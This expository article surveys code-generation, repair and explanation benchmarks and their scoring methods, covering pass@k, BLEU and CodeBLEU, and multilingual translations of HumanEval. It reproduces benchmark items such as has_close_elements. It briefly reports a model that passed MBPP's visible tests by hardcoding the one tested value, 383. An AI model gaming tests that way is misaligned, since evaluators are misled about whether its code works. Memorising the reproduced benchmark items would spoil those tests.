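# Benchmarks of code synthesis, repair and explanation across programming languages, 2021–2023

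## What the benchmarks ask and how they score answers

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same problems to several language models, the systems behind tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and compare the scores. The number of benchmarks grew rapidly between 2021 and 2023, first for Python and then for many other programming languages. Most set one or more of three tasks. Synthesis means writing code from a description in natural language. Repair, which some papers call correction or bug fixing, means changing faulty code so that it works correctly. Explanation means describing in natural language what a piece of code does.

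Papers use "synthesis", "repair" and "explanation" for rather different tasks and score them by different rules. Following one small function through all three helps show the differences.

### One function, three tasks

The first problem in HumanEval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021, asks for a Python function named `has_close_elements`. Here is a lightly simplified version with a correct body, shorter variable names and a reworded docstring:

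```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    """Check whether any two of the numbers lie
    closer together than the threshold.
    >>> has_close_elements([1.0, 2.0, 3.0], 0.5)
    False
    """
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i != j:
                distance = abs(a - b)
                if distance < threshold:
                    return True
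    return False
```

The text between the triple quotes is the docstring, the comment attached to a function that says what it should do. This one ends with an example: the line after `>>>` is a call, and the line below it is the result the call should give. OpenAI's original docstring has a second example, in which two of the numbers lie 0.2 apart, the threshold is 0.3 and the result is True. The body compares every number with every other number and returns True as soon as one distance falls below the threshold. The `abs` matters because it drops the minus sign, which turns a difference into a distance. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OCTOPACK*, deleted it to make a faulty version:

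```python
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i != j:
                distance = a - b
                if distance < threshold:
                    return True
    return False
```

The docstring's first example is the list [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] with threshold 0.5. No two of these numbers are closer than 1.0, so the function should return False. The faulty body skips comparing 1.0 with itself, then computes 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. Because −1.0 is less than 0.5, the function returns True on its first comparison. With `abs` in place, that distance is 1.0, and no pair is below the threshold, so the function returns False.

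With a positive threshold, the faulty function returns True for every list of two or more numbers, because subtracting the larger of any two numbers from the smaller gives zero or less.

In synthesis, the model receives a function's first line and docstring and must write the body. In repair, it receives the faulty body with an instruction to fix the bugs; Muennighoff and colleagues also supply the tests that the repaired function must pass. In explanation, it receives the correct body without the docstring and must describe it; Muennighoff and colleagues limit the description to 213 characters.

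### HumanEval and MBPP

OpenAI built HumanEval to measure Codex, its first model specialised in code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the benchmark's 164 Python problems. Each has a function header, a docstring, a correct body and several unit tests, 7.7 on average. A unit test runs the code on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. The problems call for language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and some resemble easy software interview questions.

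The team wrote the problems by hand to limit contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Codex had trained on Python files from 54 million public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. More than ten public repositories there already held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, so existing problems would have tested memory as much as skill.

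A month later Google published MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers with basic knowledge of Python to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests. The benchmark has 974 tasks for entry-level programmers, and the median solution is five lines long. In a random sample of 100 tasks, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved processing lists (a task could count in more than one category).

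The problems varied in quality. Some statements were ambiguous, such as a request to "count the number of squares in a rectangle", and some functions took oddly arranged inputs. Austin and colleagues therefore checked and edited 426 of the problems by hand. On 100 problems that exist in both forms, their largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited versions, so changes to wording and test design alone raised the score by 16 points.

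MBPP also differs from HumanEval in that its prompt contains the same three tests used to score the answer. In one task, the model had to recognise Woodall numbers, a particular integer sequence. The only Woodall number in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else. Such cases were rare, and showing the model one test instead of three reduced the number of solved problems by only three. Still, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) argue in *MultiPL-E* that hidden tests make for a much better evaluation, and they removed the tests from the prompts when they adapted MBPP.

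Both benchmarks cover only Python. Cassano and colleagues say this is because machine learning researchers know Python well and because it is the best-represented language in training data. Since models have seen more Python than any other language, a Python score is likely to overstate a model's ability. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, find that research is still biased towards Python and other languages with plentiful data, and that models perform worse in languages such as Rust and OCaml.

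### The models of 2021–2023

Five models recur in the studies of these years:

- Codex (OpenAI, 2021) is a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code; its descendants powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types.
- ChatGPT (OpenAI, late 2022) is a general chat assistant, which most early studies used in its GPT-3.5 version.
- GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) is ChatGPT's larger successor, with weights that OpenAI has kept closed.
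- StarCoder (BigCode, 2023) is an open model for code, meaning that anyone can download its weights.
- WizardCoder (2023) is a version of StarCoder that its makers trained further on instructions generated with OpenAI's models.

StarCoder and WizardCoder both have roughly 16 billion parameters, but evaluators prompt them differently. StarCoder is a base model, which only continues text, so an evaluator gets a function from it by supplying the header and docstring, as Chen and colleagues did with Codex. They also had to cut off the output at markers such as the start of the next function, because the model would otherwise keep writing more functions. WizardCoder is an instruction-tuned model, meaning it was further trained to follow requests, so the evaluator can simply ask for the function.

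A base model handles synthesis well enough because code naturally follows a docstring, but explanations are harder to get this way. When Muennighoff and colleagues prompted StarCoder to describe a function, it produced more code. GPT-4, in contrast, did not continue from a function header they had started for it, so they left the header out of its repair and synthesis prompts. A gap between two models' scores can therefore come partly from the form of the prompt, and a fair comparison has to give each model a prompt it can use.

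### Marking by resemblance and marking by running

Similarity scoring compares an answer with a reference answer, the correct code or text that comes with the problem. The strictest form, exact match, gives credit only when the two are identical. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts how many short runs of words the answer shares with the reference, and METEOR is a related measure that researchers have applied to explanations. These scores take little compute, need no tests, and work on prose as well as code. But similarity doesn't reliably indicate correctness, as suggested by the two bodies above, which differ by a single call to `abs`.

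Execution-based scoring runs the answer against the unit tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful program can do no damage. An answer counts as correct only if it passes every test. `has_close_elements` has seven tests, four where the correct result is True and three where it is False. The faulty version always returns True, so it passes four tests and gets no credit. A function that sorts the list and compares only neighbouring numbers gets full marks, even though it shares little text with the reference. Wrong answers can still pass if the tests are too weak, and Austin and colleagues estimated that about 12% of the MBPP answers they had counted as correct would fail tougher tests. According to Jiang and colleagues, execution-based scoring is nevertheless now standard for code generation, and BLEU and related metrics have become marginal in that research.

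Explanations of code are harder to score because they can't be run against tests. Chen and colleagues trained a variant of Codex to write docstrings from code, then graded 1,640 of them by hand, ten for each problem. They accepted a docstring only if it specified the code accurately and uniquely, and about 20% passed. Typical failures left out a detail, such as rounding to two decimal places, or made up a different problem based on the function's name. Hand grading on this scale is slow, which is largely why later benchmarks went back to similarity scores for explanations or looked for a way to score them with tests.

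### Counting successes: pass@k

Language models usually sample from a range of likely answers, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual measure under execution-based scoring is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems.

The obvious way to measure it is to draw k answers, see whether any passes, and repeat for every problem. Chen and colleagues point out that this gives noisy results, since each problem contributes only a yes or a no. They draw a larger number of answers n instead (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and calculate for each problem

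pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all the groups of k answers that one could pick from the n. The numerator counts the groups made up entirely of failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random group of k contains no passing answer, and one minus that is the chance that it contains at least one. If fewer than k answers failed, every group must include a success and the estimate is 1.

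If a model gives 20 answers to a problem and 5 pass, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 15/20, or 25%, the share of answers that passed. For k = 5, 3,003 of the 15,504 possible groups of five answers contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 81%.

Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of computing 1 − 0.75⁵ from the 25%, which gives about 76%, is too low on average. It treats the five answers as if each went back into the pool before the next was drawn, so the same failure can turn up twice. Suppose a model has an even chance of success on each try, so that two tries produce at least one success 75% of the time, and only two answers are drawn. Both answers fail a quarter of the time and both pass a quarter of the time, and in these cases the formula and the shortcut agree, giving 0 and 1 respectively. In the remaining half, one answer passes, and the formula gives 1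 while the shortcut gives 0.75. The formula therefore averages 75%, the correct value, while the shortcut averages 62.5%. The shortcut's error shrinks as n grows, so a team that drew more samples would appear to have the better model.

Averaging over problems also hides how a model's correct answers are distributed among them. A pass@1 of 25% can mean that a model solves every problem a quarter of the time, or that it always solves the same quarter of the problems and never the rest. With 20 answers per problem, the first model has a pass@5 of 81%, while the second model's is still 25%.

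Real models fall in between. The largest Codex of 2021 scored 28.8% at pass@1, 46.8% at pass@10 and 72.3% at pass@100. If it had had the same 28.8% chance on every problem, it would have scored about 97% at pass@10, so its successes were concentrated on the easier problems. In examples from Chen and colleagues, a single answer had a 0.9 chance of passing when the task was to add one to each number in a list, and a 0.005 chance when it was to undo a scrambling of letters in groups of three. The gap between one try and several can still be wide in newer models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports a model that scored 45.2% at pass@1 and 92.0% at pass@8 on HumanEval.

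A score therefore means little without its k. Austin and colleagues counted an MBPP problem as solved if any of 80 answers passed, and their headline result was 59.6% for a model of 137 billion parameters. In a near-identical run that solved 58.4% of the problems, only 16.8% of the individual answers were correct. The headline result is about twice Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval, but the 16.8% is more comparable to Codex's score, though the two benchmarks use different problems.

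The right k depends on the use. Pass@1 is appropriate when a programmer looks at one suggestion, and pass@100 when something, in practice a set of tests, can pick out the good answer among a hundred.

### Temperature

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A setting called temperature (T) controls how much the sampled answers vary by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.2 raises the more likely one to about 88%, while 0.8 raises it only to about 62%. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

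Low temperatures tend to do best for pass@1 because they keep the model close to its most probable answers. Higher temperatures make individual answers worse on average but more varied, which helps when k is large because pass@k needs only one success. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Austin and colleagues found the same tradeoff on MBPP, where higher temperatures overtook lower ones within ten samples.

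In the example of 20 answers, greedy decoding would make all 20 the same, so either all or none would pass, and pass@5 would equal pass@1. Studies that report only pass@1 often take a single greedy answer per problem, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) does. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it scores only the model's most likely answer, whereas pass@1 from many samples is an average over the model's answers. The two scores can differ by a few points for the same model.

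### HumanEval today

HumanEval no longer separates the best models. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that frontier models reached 95% or above on both HumanEval and MBPP in 2024–2025, and it attributes most of the remaining errors to noise in the datasets. A score of 95% on HumanEval leaves about eight of its 164 problems unsolved. A table of OpenAI's results that Ecosyste.ms reproduces lists o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from early 2025, at 97.6%, which leaves about four. Because so few problems remain and some of them are probably faulty, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one current model is better than another. The same problems separated models easily in 2021, when Codex solved 28.8% of them and GPT-3 solved none.

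## CodeXGLUE: scoring by resemblance to a reference answer

A few months before HumanEval appeared, a team drawn mostly from Microsoft released a much larger collection that scores generated code without running it. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, brought together 14 datasets for ten tasks. Some of the tasks only involve classifying or finding code, such as spotting security flaws in C functions or matching a Python function to a search query. Others involve translating between Java and C#, or completing a line of Python or Java. Three correspond to synthesis, repair and explanation:

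| Task (CodeXGLUE's name) | Dataset | Languages | Test examples | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis (text-to-code generation) | CONCODE | Java | 2,000 | CodeBLEU |
| Repair (code repair) | Bugs2Fix | Java | 12,380 | Exact match |
| Explanation (code summarization) | CodeSearchNet | Python, Java, PHP, JavaScript, Ruby, Go | 52,561 | BLEU |

The synthesis examples come from about 33,000 Java projects on GitHub. The model receives a comment describing a function, plus the names and types of the other variables and functions in the same class, and must write the function. In the explanation task, it receives a function, and the reference answer is the first paragraph of that function's documentation.

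The explanation data covers six languages but uses different functions for each. CodeBERT, a 2020 model with 125 million parameters, scored 12.2 BLEU on Ruby and 25.2 on PHP. The PHP functions may be simpler or their comments more formulaic, so the gap doesn't show that CodeBERT is better at explaining PHP.

### Bug fixes from GitHub

Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018) collected the repair data for *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*. They searched public GitHub activity from March 2011 to October 2017 and found about ten million commits (saved changes to a project) whose messages combined "fix" or "solve" with a word such as "bug" or "error". Two of the researchers judged 97.6% of a sample of 384 commits to be real bug fixes. The team kept the 787,178 commits that changed existing Java code in no more than five files, and paired each altered method (a function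 inside a Java class) with its earlier version. In one pair, a method that should find the smallest number in a list returns the first number instead, and the developer's fix calls `min`.

Programmers invent so many different names that raw code is hard for a small model to learn from. Tufano and colleagues therefore replaced most names and values with placeholders such as `VAR_1` and `METHOD_1`, but kept 272 very common ones. They also discarded every pair whose two versions became identical as a result. CodeXGLUE uses the methods of up to 100 tokens, divided into a small set (up to 50 tokens) and a medium set (51 to 100). Each method appears without the class and project it would need to run.

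### How the three scores work

Suppose a Java method should return the larger of two numbers, and a developer has fixed it. The first line below is the developer's fix, which serves as the reference answer. The other two are answers from two imaginary models:

```java
return a > b ? a : b;    // reference answer
return a < b ? a : b;    // the original bug, unchanged
return Math.max(a, b);   // a correct rewrite
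```

The reference means "if a is greater than b, return a, otherwise return b". The second line returns the smaller number. The third uses Java's built-in function and is correct.

Exact match gives both answers zero, because neither is identical to the reference.

BLEU starts by splitting the code into tokens. The reference has nine: `return`, `a`, `>`, `b`, `?`, `a`, `:`, `b` and `;`. For each run length from one to four tokens, BLEU then calculates the share of the answer's runs that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference.

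| Length of run | Unchanged bug | Correct rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| 2 tokens | 6 of 8 | 0 of 9 |
| 3 tokens | 4 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| 4 tokens | 3 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| **BLEU (0–100)** | **66** | **0** |

The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, which is the fourth root of their product. If the answer is shorter than the reference, a brevity penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. Without this penalty, a model could score well by producing only the few tokens most likely to match.

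The zero is an extreme case. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, and for short texts they use a smoothed version in which having no matches at one run length doesn't make the whole score zero. Shared code around the changed line also narrows the gap. With the header `int larger(int a, int b)` and the braces included, the bug still outscores the rewrite, 86 to 54.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to fix such problems by adding information about how code is built. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts:

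CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

- BLEU is the ordinary score.
- BLEU_weight compares single tokens, but a keyword of the language, such as `int` or `return`, counts five times as much as any other token.
- Match_ast compares syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest inside one another. It ignores the leaves of the tree, where the names are.
- Match_df compares data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value.

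The last two parts help in some cases. Both give full marks to a correct answer that differs from the reference only in its variable names. Ren and colleagues also describe a function that should return `y` but returns `x`. The function scores 95 on BLEU and 100 on the syntax tree, and only the data flow reveals the mistake.

But CodeBLEU doesn't detect the bug in the `larger` method. Replacing `>` with `<` changes only a leaf of the syntax tree, and every variable still gets its value from the same place, so the buggy version gets full marks for syntax and data flow. With equal weights, its CodeBLEU is 96, ten points above its BLEU. The correct rewrite could reach at most 84, even with full marks on those two parts. Ren and colleagues recommend giving them 80% of the weight, which would raise the buggy version's score to 98.

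### The baseline that changes nothing

This problem is especially serious in repair, because a faulty method and its fix are nearly the same text. Lu and colleagues included a baseline that returns the faulty method unchanged, and compared it with three models trained on the Bugs2Fix examples:

| Method | BLEU, small | Exact match, small | BLEU, medium | Exact match, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
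| Unchanged copy | 78.06 | 0% | 90.91 | 0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

On the small methods, the buggy code copied unchanged has a higher BLEU score than the output of every trained model. On the medium ones, CodeBERT scores only 0.16 points higher than the copy, although it reproduced the developer's fix for 5.2% of the bugs and the copy fixed none. The copy could not score above zero on exact match because Tufano and colleagues had removed all pairs in which the buggy and fixed code were identical.

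CodeXGLUE sensibly ranks repair models by exact match, but this metric rejects every correct fix that differs from the developer's. CodeBERT's scores of 16.4% and 5.2% therefore probably underestimate how many bugs it fixed, and Bugs2Fix has no unit tests that could measure the size of the underestimate.

Haque, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *FixEval*, made the same comparison on data that has tests. They paired rejected submissions to programming contests with the same user's accepted solution, in Java and Python, and collected about 25 test cases per problem. On the Java programs, an unchanged copy of the rejected program scored 80.3 BLEU and 75.4 CodeBLEU, while CodeT5, a 2021 model that they trained on the task, scored 62.5 and 63.7. The order reversed when they ran a sample of the programs, with a pass@1 of 0% for the copy and 10.9% for CodeT5.

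CodeT5's exact match on the full Java test set was only 2.5%. The two percentages come from different sets of programs, but such a large gap suggests that most of its working repairs didn't match the reference. BLEU and CodeBLEU therefore scored the faulty code too high, and exact match scored the repairs too low.

The best model in CodeXGLUE's synthesis results, a version of GPT-2 that Lu and colleagues trained further on Java, scored 36.0 on CodeBLEU, and 20.1% of its functions were identical to the reference (exact match). Neither metric measures whether the other functions worked.

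### The case for similarity scoring

Ren and colleagues object that testing code by running it requires a separate setup for each programming language, with the right compiler and enough computing power. A similarity score needs only the generated code and the reference answer, so it can cover fragments of large projects that are hard to run on their own. This allowed CodeXGLUE to include 12,380 repair problems, while HumanEval has 164 problems.

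*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) adds that small models may pass too few tests for a benchmark like HumanEval to rank them reliably, and that some failed answers are worse than others. It compares two wrong answers to the task of removing empty (`None`) values from a dictionary. One filters the dictionary but has a stray bracket, and the other just lists all the values. Both fail every test, but a programmer could repair the first in seconds.

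The second argument is a good reason to measure partial success. It supports BLEU only if answers with higher scores are closer to working, and the evidence for that is weak.

### How well similarity tracks correctness

Ren and colleagues had ten programmers rate answers from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and compared each system's average rating with its automatic scores. For repair, the correlation was 0.98 for CodeBLEU and 0.92 for BLEU, where 1 would be perfect. These figures are based on only three systems (four for synthesis and translation), and with so few, almost any score that puts the systems in the right order will correlate highly. All three repair systems had BLEU scores above 90, but their average ratings from the programmers ranged from 1.4 to 2.0.

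In a larger test by Evtikhiev and colleagues, developers graded answers from five models, including Codex, to short Python tasks from the question site Stack Overflow. The researchers also mixed the answers to create many artificial models of slightly different quality. When two models' scores were less than five points apart, none of the six similarity metrics could identify with 95% certainty which model developers preferred. On a second dataset, of classes describing cards in the game Hearthstone, a two-point difference was enough. CodeBLEU did no better than general translation metrics. For one Stack Overflow task, to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c', the answer `set(['a','b','b'])` got a BLEU score of 48, although it neither joins the strings nor copies them correctly.

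Codex was left out of the Hearthstone comparison because it reproduced the reference answers, evidently from memory. Contamination can inflate any benchmark score, but it is a particular risk for similarity scores, which give the most credit for repeating the reference word for word. CodeXGLUE's code comes largely from public repositories, which also supply much of the training data for code models.

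Part of the problem is that all programs in a language share a lot of text. Two unrelated Java methods will both contain sequences like `) {`, which raise their BLEU score without making them alike in any useful sense. Eghbali and Pradel (2022) addressed this with *CrystalBLEU*, which excludes the most common runs of tokens in a large body of code from the count. They report that it separates similar from dissimilar programs 1.9 to 4.5 times better than BLEU and an earlier variant for code. The score measures resemblance better, but a program that differs from the reference by only one wrong operator can still score highly.

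Tests on newer models give similar results. *PCEval* (2026) evaluates code for Arduino circuit boards in a simulator. In one of its tasks, GPT-4.1's working programs averaged a CodeBLEU of 0.53 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and its failing programs averaged 0.52. According to the paper, this may be because a small error, such as a wrong pin number, can stop a program from working while hardly changing its score. *CONCUR* (2026), which tests programs that do several things at once, found a somewhat higher median score for correct programs, but some incorrect programs scored above correct ones. CodeBLEU therefore gives a little information about correctness, but far too little to determine whether a particular program works.

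### Where similarity scores remain in use

Tests are now the standard way to score generated code, but papers often still report similarity as a secondary measure. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) reports CodeBLEU alongside pass@k. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) uses CodeBLEU to supplement tests of translated code, but warns that it doesn't guarantee equivalent behaviour.

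Scoring by resemblance has a larger role where tests are scarce or running the code reveals only part of what matters. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) scores scripts for simulated driving scenarios with CrystalBLEU and also checks whether they compile and produce a simulation. *CIgrate* (2025) uses CrystalBLEU to score configuration files that a model has converted from one automated build service to another. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) applies the metrics to plagiarism detection, where the goal is to find resemblance.

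Benchmarks were slower to stop using similarity scores for explanations than for generated code. *CodeScope* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) criticised CodeXGLUE for relying on matching metrics and introduced a system that runs generated code in 14 languages, but it still scored summaries with BLEU, METEOR and similar measures. CodeXGLUE's explanation task also remained in use for the open models of 2023. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (Szalontai, Szalay and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama scored about 21 BLEU on it, within the range of 12 to 25 that CodeBERT, with about a hundredth as many parameters, had scored across the six languages.

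## MultiPL-E, MBXP and HumanEval-X: one problem set translated into many languages

CodeXGLUE's explanation scores can't be compared between languages because each language has its own set of functions. A parallel benchmark allows such comparisons by posing the same problems in every language it covers. In 2022, three teams built parallel benchmarks from HumanEval and MBPP: MultiPL-E, Amazon's MBXP, and HumanEval-X, from Tsinghua University and two companies. All three benchmarks run the answers against tests. Ren and colleagues had objected that this requires a separate setup for every language, and MultiPL-E best shows how small that setup can be.

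### How MultiPL-E translates a problem

Translating arbitrary Python programs into Rust or Perl is hard. Cassano and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty because the model being tested writes the function body, so a synthesis benchmark doesn't need translated solutions. They wrote 18 small compilers, one per language, which translate only the function header, the unit tests, the docstring and, where the language requires them, the types. The JavaScript compiler has 45 lines of code and the longest, for Swift, has 479. About 20 more lines per language run the generated programs.

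Under these rules, the simplified `has_close_elements` from the first section becomes this prompt in Rust:

```rust
/// Check whether any two of the numbers lie
/// closer together than the threshold.
/// >>> has_close_elements(vec![1.0, 2.0, 3.0], 0.5)
/// false
fn has_close_elements(numbers: Vec<f64>, threshold: f64) -> bool {
```

The model continues from the opening brace. The Python list has become a `Vec`, and the header now gives a type for each argument and for the result. The prompt doesn't name the language, so the model has to infer it from the syntax and vocabulary.

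Values need the most care, because many Python types have no exact counterpart elsewhere:

- JavaScript has no standard tuple (a fixed group of values, such as `(1, 2)`), so tuples and lists both become arrays.
- Python lets a function return either a number or `None`, a type called `Optional`. Rust and Scala require a wrapper around such a value, so 5 becomes `Some(5)`.
- Perl has no Booleans. True becomes 1 and False becomes an empty string.
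- R programmers mostly use vectors, which can't be nested or mix types. Simple lists become vectors, and the rest become R lists.
- Bash functions don't declare their arguments, so comments in the prompt describe how each one is encoded. A list, for example, is a string with spaces between the items.

The compilers also replace Python vocabulary in the docstring. In one HumanEval problem, the function must return True if the keys of a dictionary are all lower case or all upper case, and False otherwise. The Perl version replaces "dictionary" with "hash", and True and False with 1 and an empty string. The examples keep Python's `>>>` marker in every language, since many languages have no equivalent.

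MBPP needed more preparation because its problems have no function headers or types. Cassano and colleagues built the headers from the tests and inferred the types from the test values.

The team dropped three of HumanEval's 164 problems because their prompts contain Python helper functions, and rewrote the tests for two others, which used random inputs. Up to five more are missing in some languages because they use types such as `Any`, which accepts every kind of value. Each language therefore has at most 161 HumanEval problems, along with at most 401 MBPP problems. The team also left out C because it has no standard list or dictionary, and SQL because its queries define tables, whereas the benchmark problems ask for functions.

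### MBXP and HumanEval-X

In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) describe a similar converter that translates the prompts and tests of MBPP, HumanEval and a set of mathematics problems into 12 languages besides Python. They call the translated MBPP "MBXP", where the X stands for any language.

Unlike MultiPL-E, MBXP includes reference solutions in the new languages, generated by a 13-billion-parameter model. These solutions allow other tasks, such as translating a function between languages or summarising it. Like MBPP, MBXP shows the model the tests that will score its answer. Cassano and colleagues consider this less reliable than hiding the tests.

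In *CodeGeeX*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) report that they created HumanEval-X by rewriting the prompt, solution and tests of all 164 HumanEval problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. This allowed them to adapt the tests to each language. For instance, Python's `bin` function turns a number into binary digits with the prefix `0b`, while the Java equivalent adds no prefix, so they removed the prefix from the Java tests. Python also rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2, whereas the usual rounding functions in the other four languages give 3, and they changed the expected results to match.

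| | MultiPL-E | MBXP | HumanEval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source problems | HumanEval and MBPP | MBPP | HumanEval |
| Languages besides Python | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Prompts and tests | Translated by rules | Translated by rules | Rewritten by hand |
| Solutions in the new languages | None | Generated by a model | Written by hand |

HumanEval-X tests translation as well as synthesis. The model receives a working solution in one language and the function header in another, and must write the body in the second. Zheng and colleagues leave out the docstring so that the model can't solve the problem from its description. Muennighoff and colleagues later extended the hand-written approach to repair and explanation in HumanEvalPack.

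### Codex in 19 languages

Cassano and colleagues tested a 2022 version of Codex, Salesforce's CodeGen with 16 billion parameters, and Meta's InCoder with 6.7 billion. They sampled 200 answers per problem at temperature 0.2 to compute pass@1.

Codex scored 45.9% on the Python version of HumanEval, up from 28.8% for the original Codex of 2021. It scored 2.3 points higher on JavaScript, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Its scores on C++, Scala and TypeScript also did not differ significantly from its Python score. It did significantly worse on the other 14 languages, though it still exceeded 40% on Java, PHP, Ruby, Rust and Lua. Its scores on R (23%), D (22%) and Racket, a relative of Lisp (18%), were among the lowest.

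Popularity explains part of this pattern. The team sorted the languages into four groups by their share of GitHub activity and their rank in the TIOBE index of programming language popularity. All three models did best on the most popular group. But Lua, with only 0.2% of GitHub activity, was Codex's ninth-best language.

One reason for such exceptions may be that files in one language often contain code in another. Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained models on Python, Java or JavaScript alone and tested them on all the languages in MBXP. The Python model could write working JavaScript, which the researchers attribute to web projects that embed JavaScript in Python files, but the Java and JavaScript models scored close to zero on Python. Models trained on all three languages could solve some problems in PHP, Ruby and Kotlin, although their training data included no files in those languages.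 A language's share of GitHub is therefore only a rough guide to how much of it a model was trained on.

The order of languages also differs between models. CodeGeeX, the 13-billion-parameter open model that Zheng and colleagues introduced with HumanEval-X, scored 22.9% on Python, 20.0% on Java, 17.6% on JavaScript, 17.1% on C++ and 14.4% on Go. Go's compiler rejects any program with an unused variable or import, so many Go answers with sound logic failed to compile.

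A model may solve different problems in two languages even when its average scores in them are similar. With 100 attempts per problem, CodeGeeX solved 60.9% of the problems when all the attempts were in Python, its best language, and 63.0% when Zheng and colleagues divided the attempts among all five languages.

The two benchmarks' results match closely where they overlap. Both teams ran the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen on HumanEval's Python problems, with the same temperature and number of samples, and obtained 19.2%.

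### How much the wording of the prompt matters

A language's score also depends on choices that have little to do with the problem. Cassano and colleagues changed one feature of the HumanEval prompts at a time and ran Codex again:

| Change to the prompt | Language | Change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the arguments unnamed | Perl | −8 points |
| Replace exact types with `Any` | TypeScript | −2.5 points |
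| Use multi-line comments instead of single-line ones | PHP | −3.1 points |
| Use multi-line comments instead of single-line ones | Racket | +1.9 points |
| Name the language in a comment | D | −5 points |
| Name the language in a comment | R | −2 points |
| Name the language in a comment | Racket | +2 points |

The Perl result occurs because a Perl function receives all its arguments in one unnamed array. The MultiPL-E prompt includes a line that takes them out and names them. Without that line, the model has to work out from the description what each argument is.

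The effects of comment style are harder to explain. The team had followed the usual convention in both PHP and Racket, yet breaking it lowered Codex's performance in one language and raised it in the other. Naming the language didn't consistently help either, even though Codex often drifted from Racket into Markdown, a format for web text. The researchers suspect the cause is the standard first line of a Racket file, `#lang racket`, which looks like a Markdown heading.

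Removing exact types from the TypeScript prompts lowered Codex's score by 2.5 points, but removing type annotations from the Python prompts made no significant difference. Cassano and colleagues conclude that types don't generally guide the model towards a solution. They suggest that Codex did worse on TypeScript because prompts without exact types look less like the good TypeScript code in its training data.

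Removing the examples from the docstrings lowered scores significantly across all the languages. Translating the examples out of Python notation made no significant difference, while translating Python vocabulary raised scores slightly. Translation helped most in languages such as Bash, Perl, R and Swift.

These effects are as large as many of the gaps between languages. JavaScript's 2.3-point lead over Python is smaller than the effect of comment style in PHP, so a gap of a few points doesn't justify ranking one language above another. The 28-point gap between Python and Racket is much too large for any of these changes to explain.

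### Do good JavaScript scores rule out contamination?

The Codex model in these tests may have been trained on solutions to HumanEval's Python problems, but OpenAI has not published the model's training data. Cassano and colleagues argue that any effect was negligible. The translated problems were new, so a model that relied on memorised Python answers should have done much worse in other languages, but Codex did as well in some of them as in Python.

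The 2022 version of the paper says that Codex matches or exceeds its Python performance on "some of these new languages". The final journal version says it does so on all 18, which contradicts the paper's finding that Codex did reliably worse on 14 of them.

Even the narrower claim has a weakness. A translated problem keeps its algorithm, so a model that has memorised a Python solution could use the same steps in JavaScript. HumanEval-X's translation task shows how much a known solution can help. These are pass@1 scores for the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen:

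| Target language | From the description | From a Python solution |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 18.4% | 43.4% |
| C++ | 18.1% | 35.9% |
| Java | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| Go | 13.0% | 28.9% |

The model solved about twice as many problems in every language when it was given a Python solution instead of the description. Athiwaratkun and colleagues found a similar effect in a model trained only on Java. Its score on the Java problems in MBXP rose from 20% to 36% when the prompt included a Python solution, although the model could write almost no Python.

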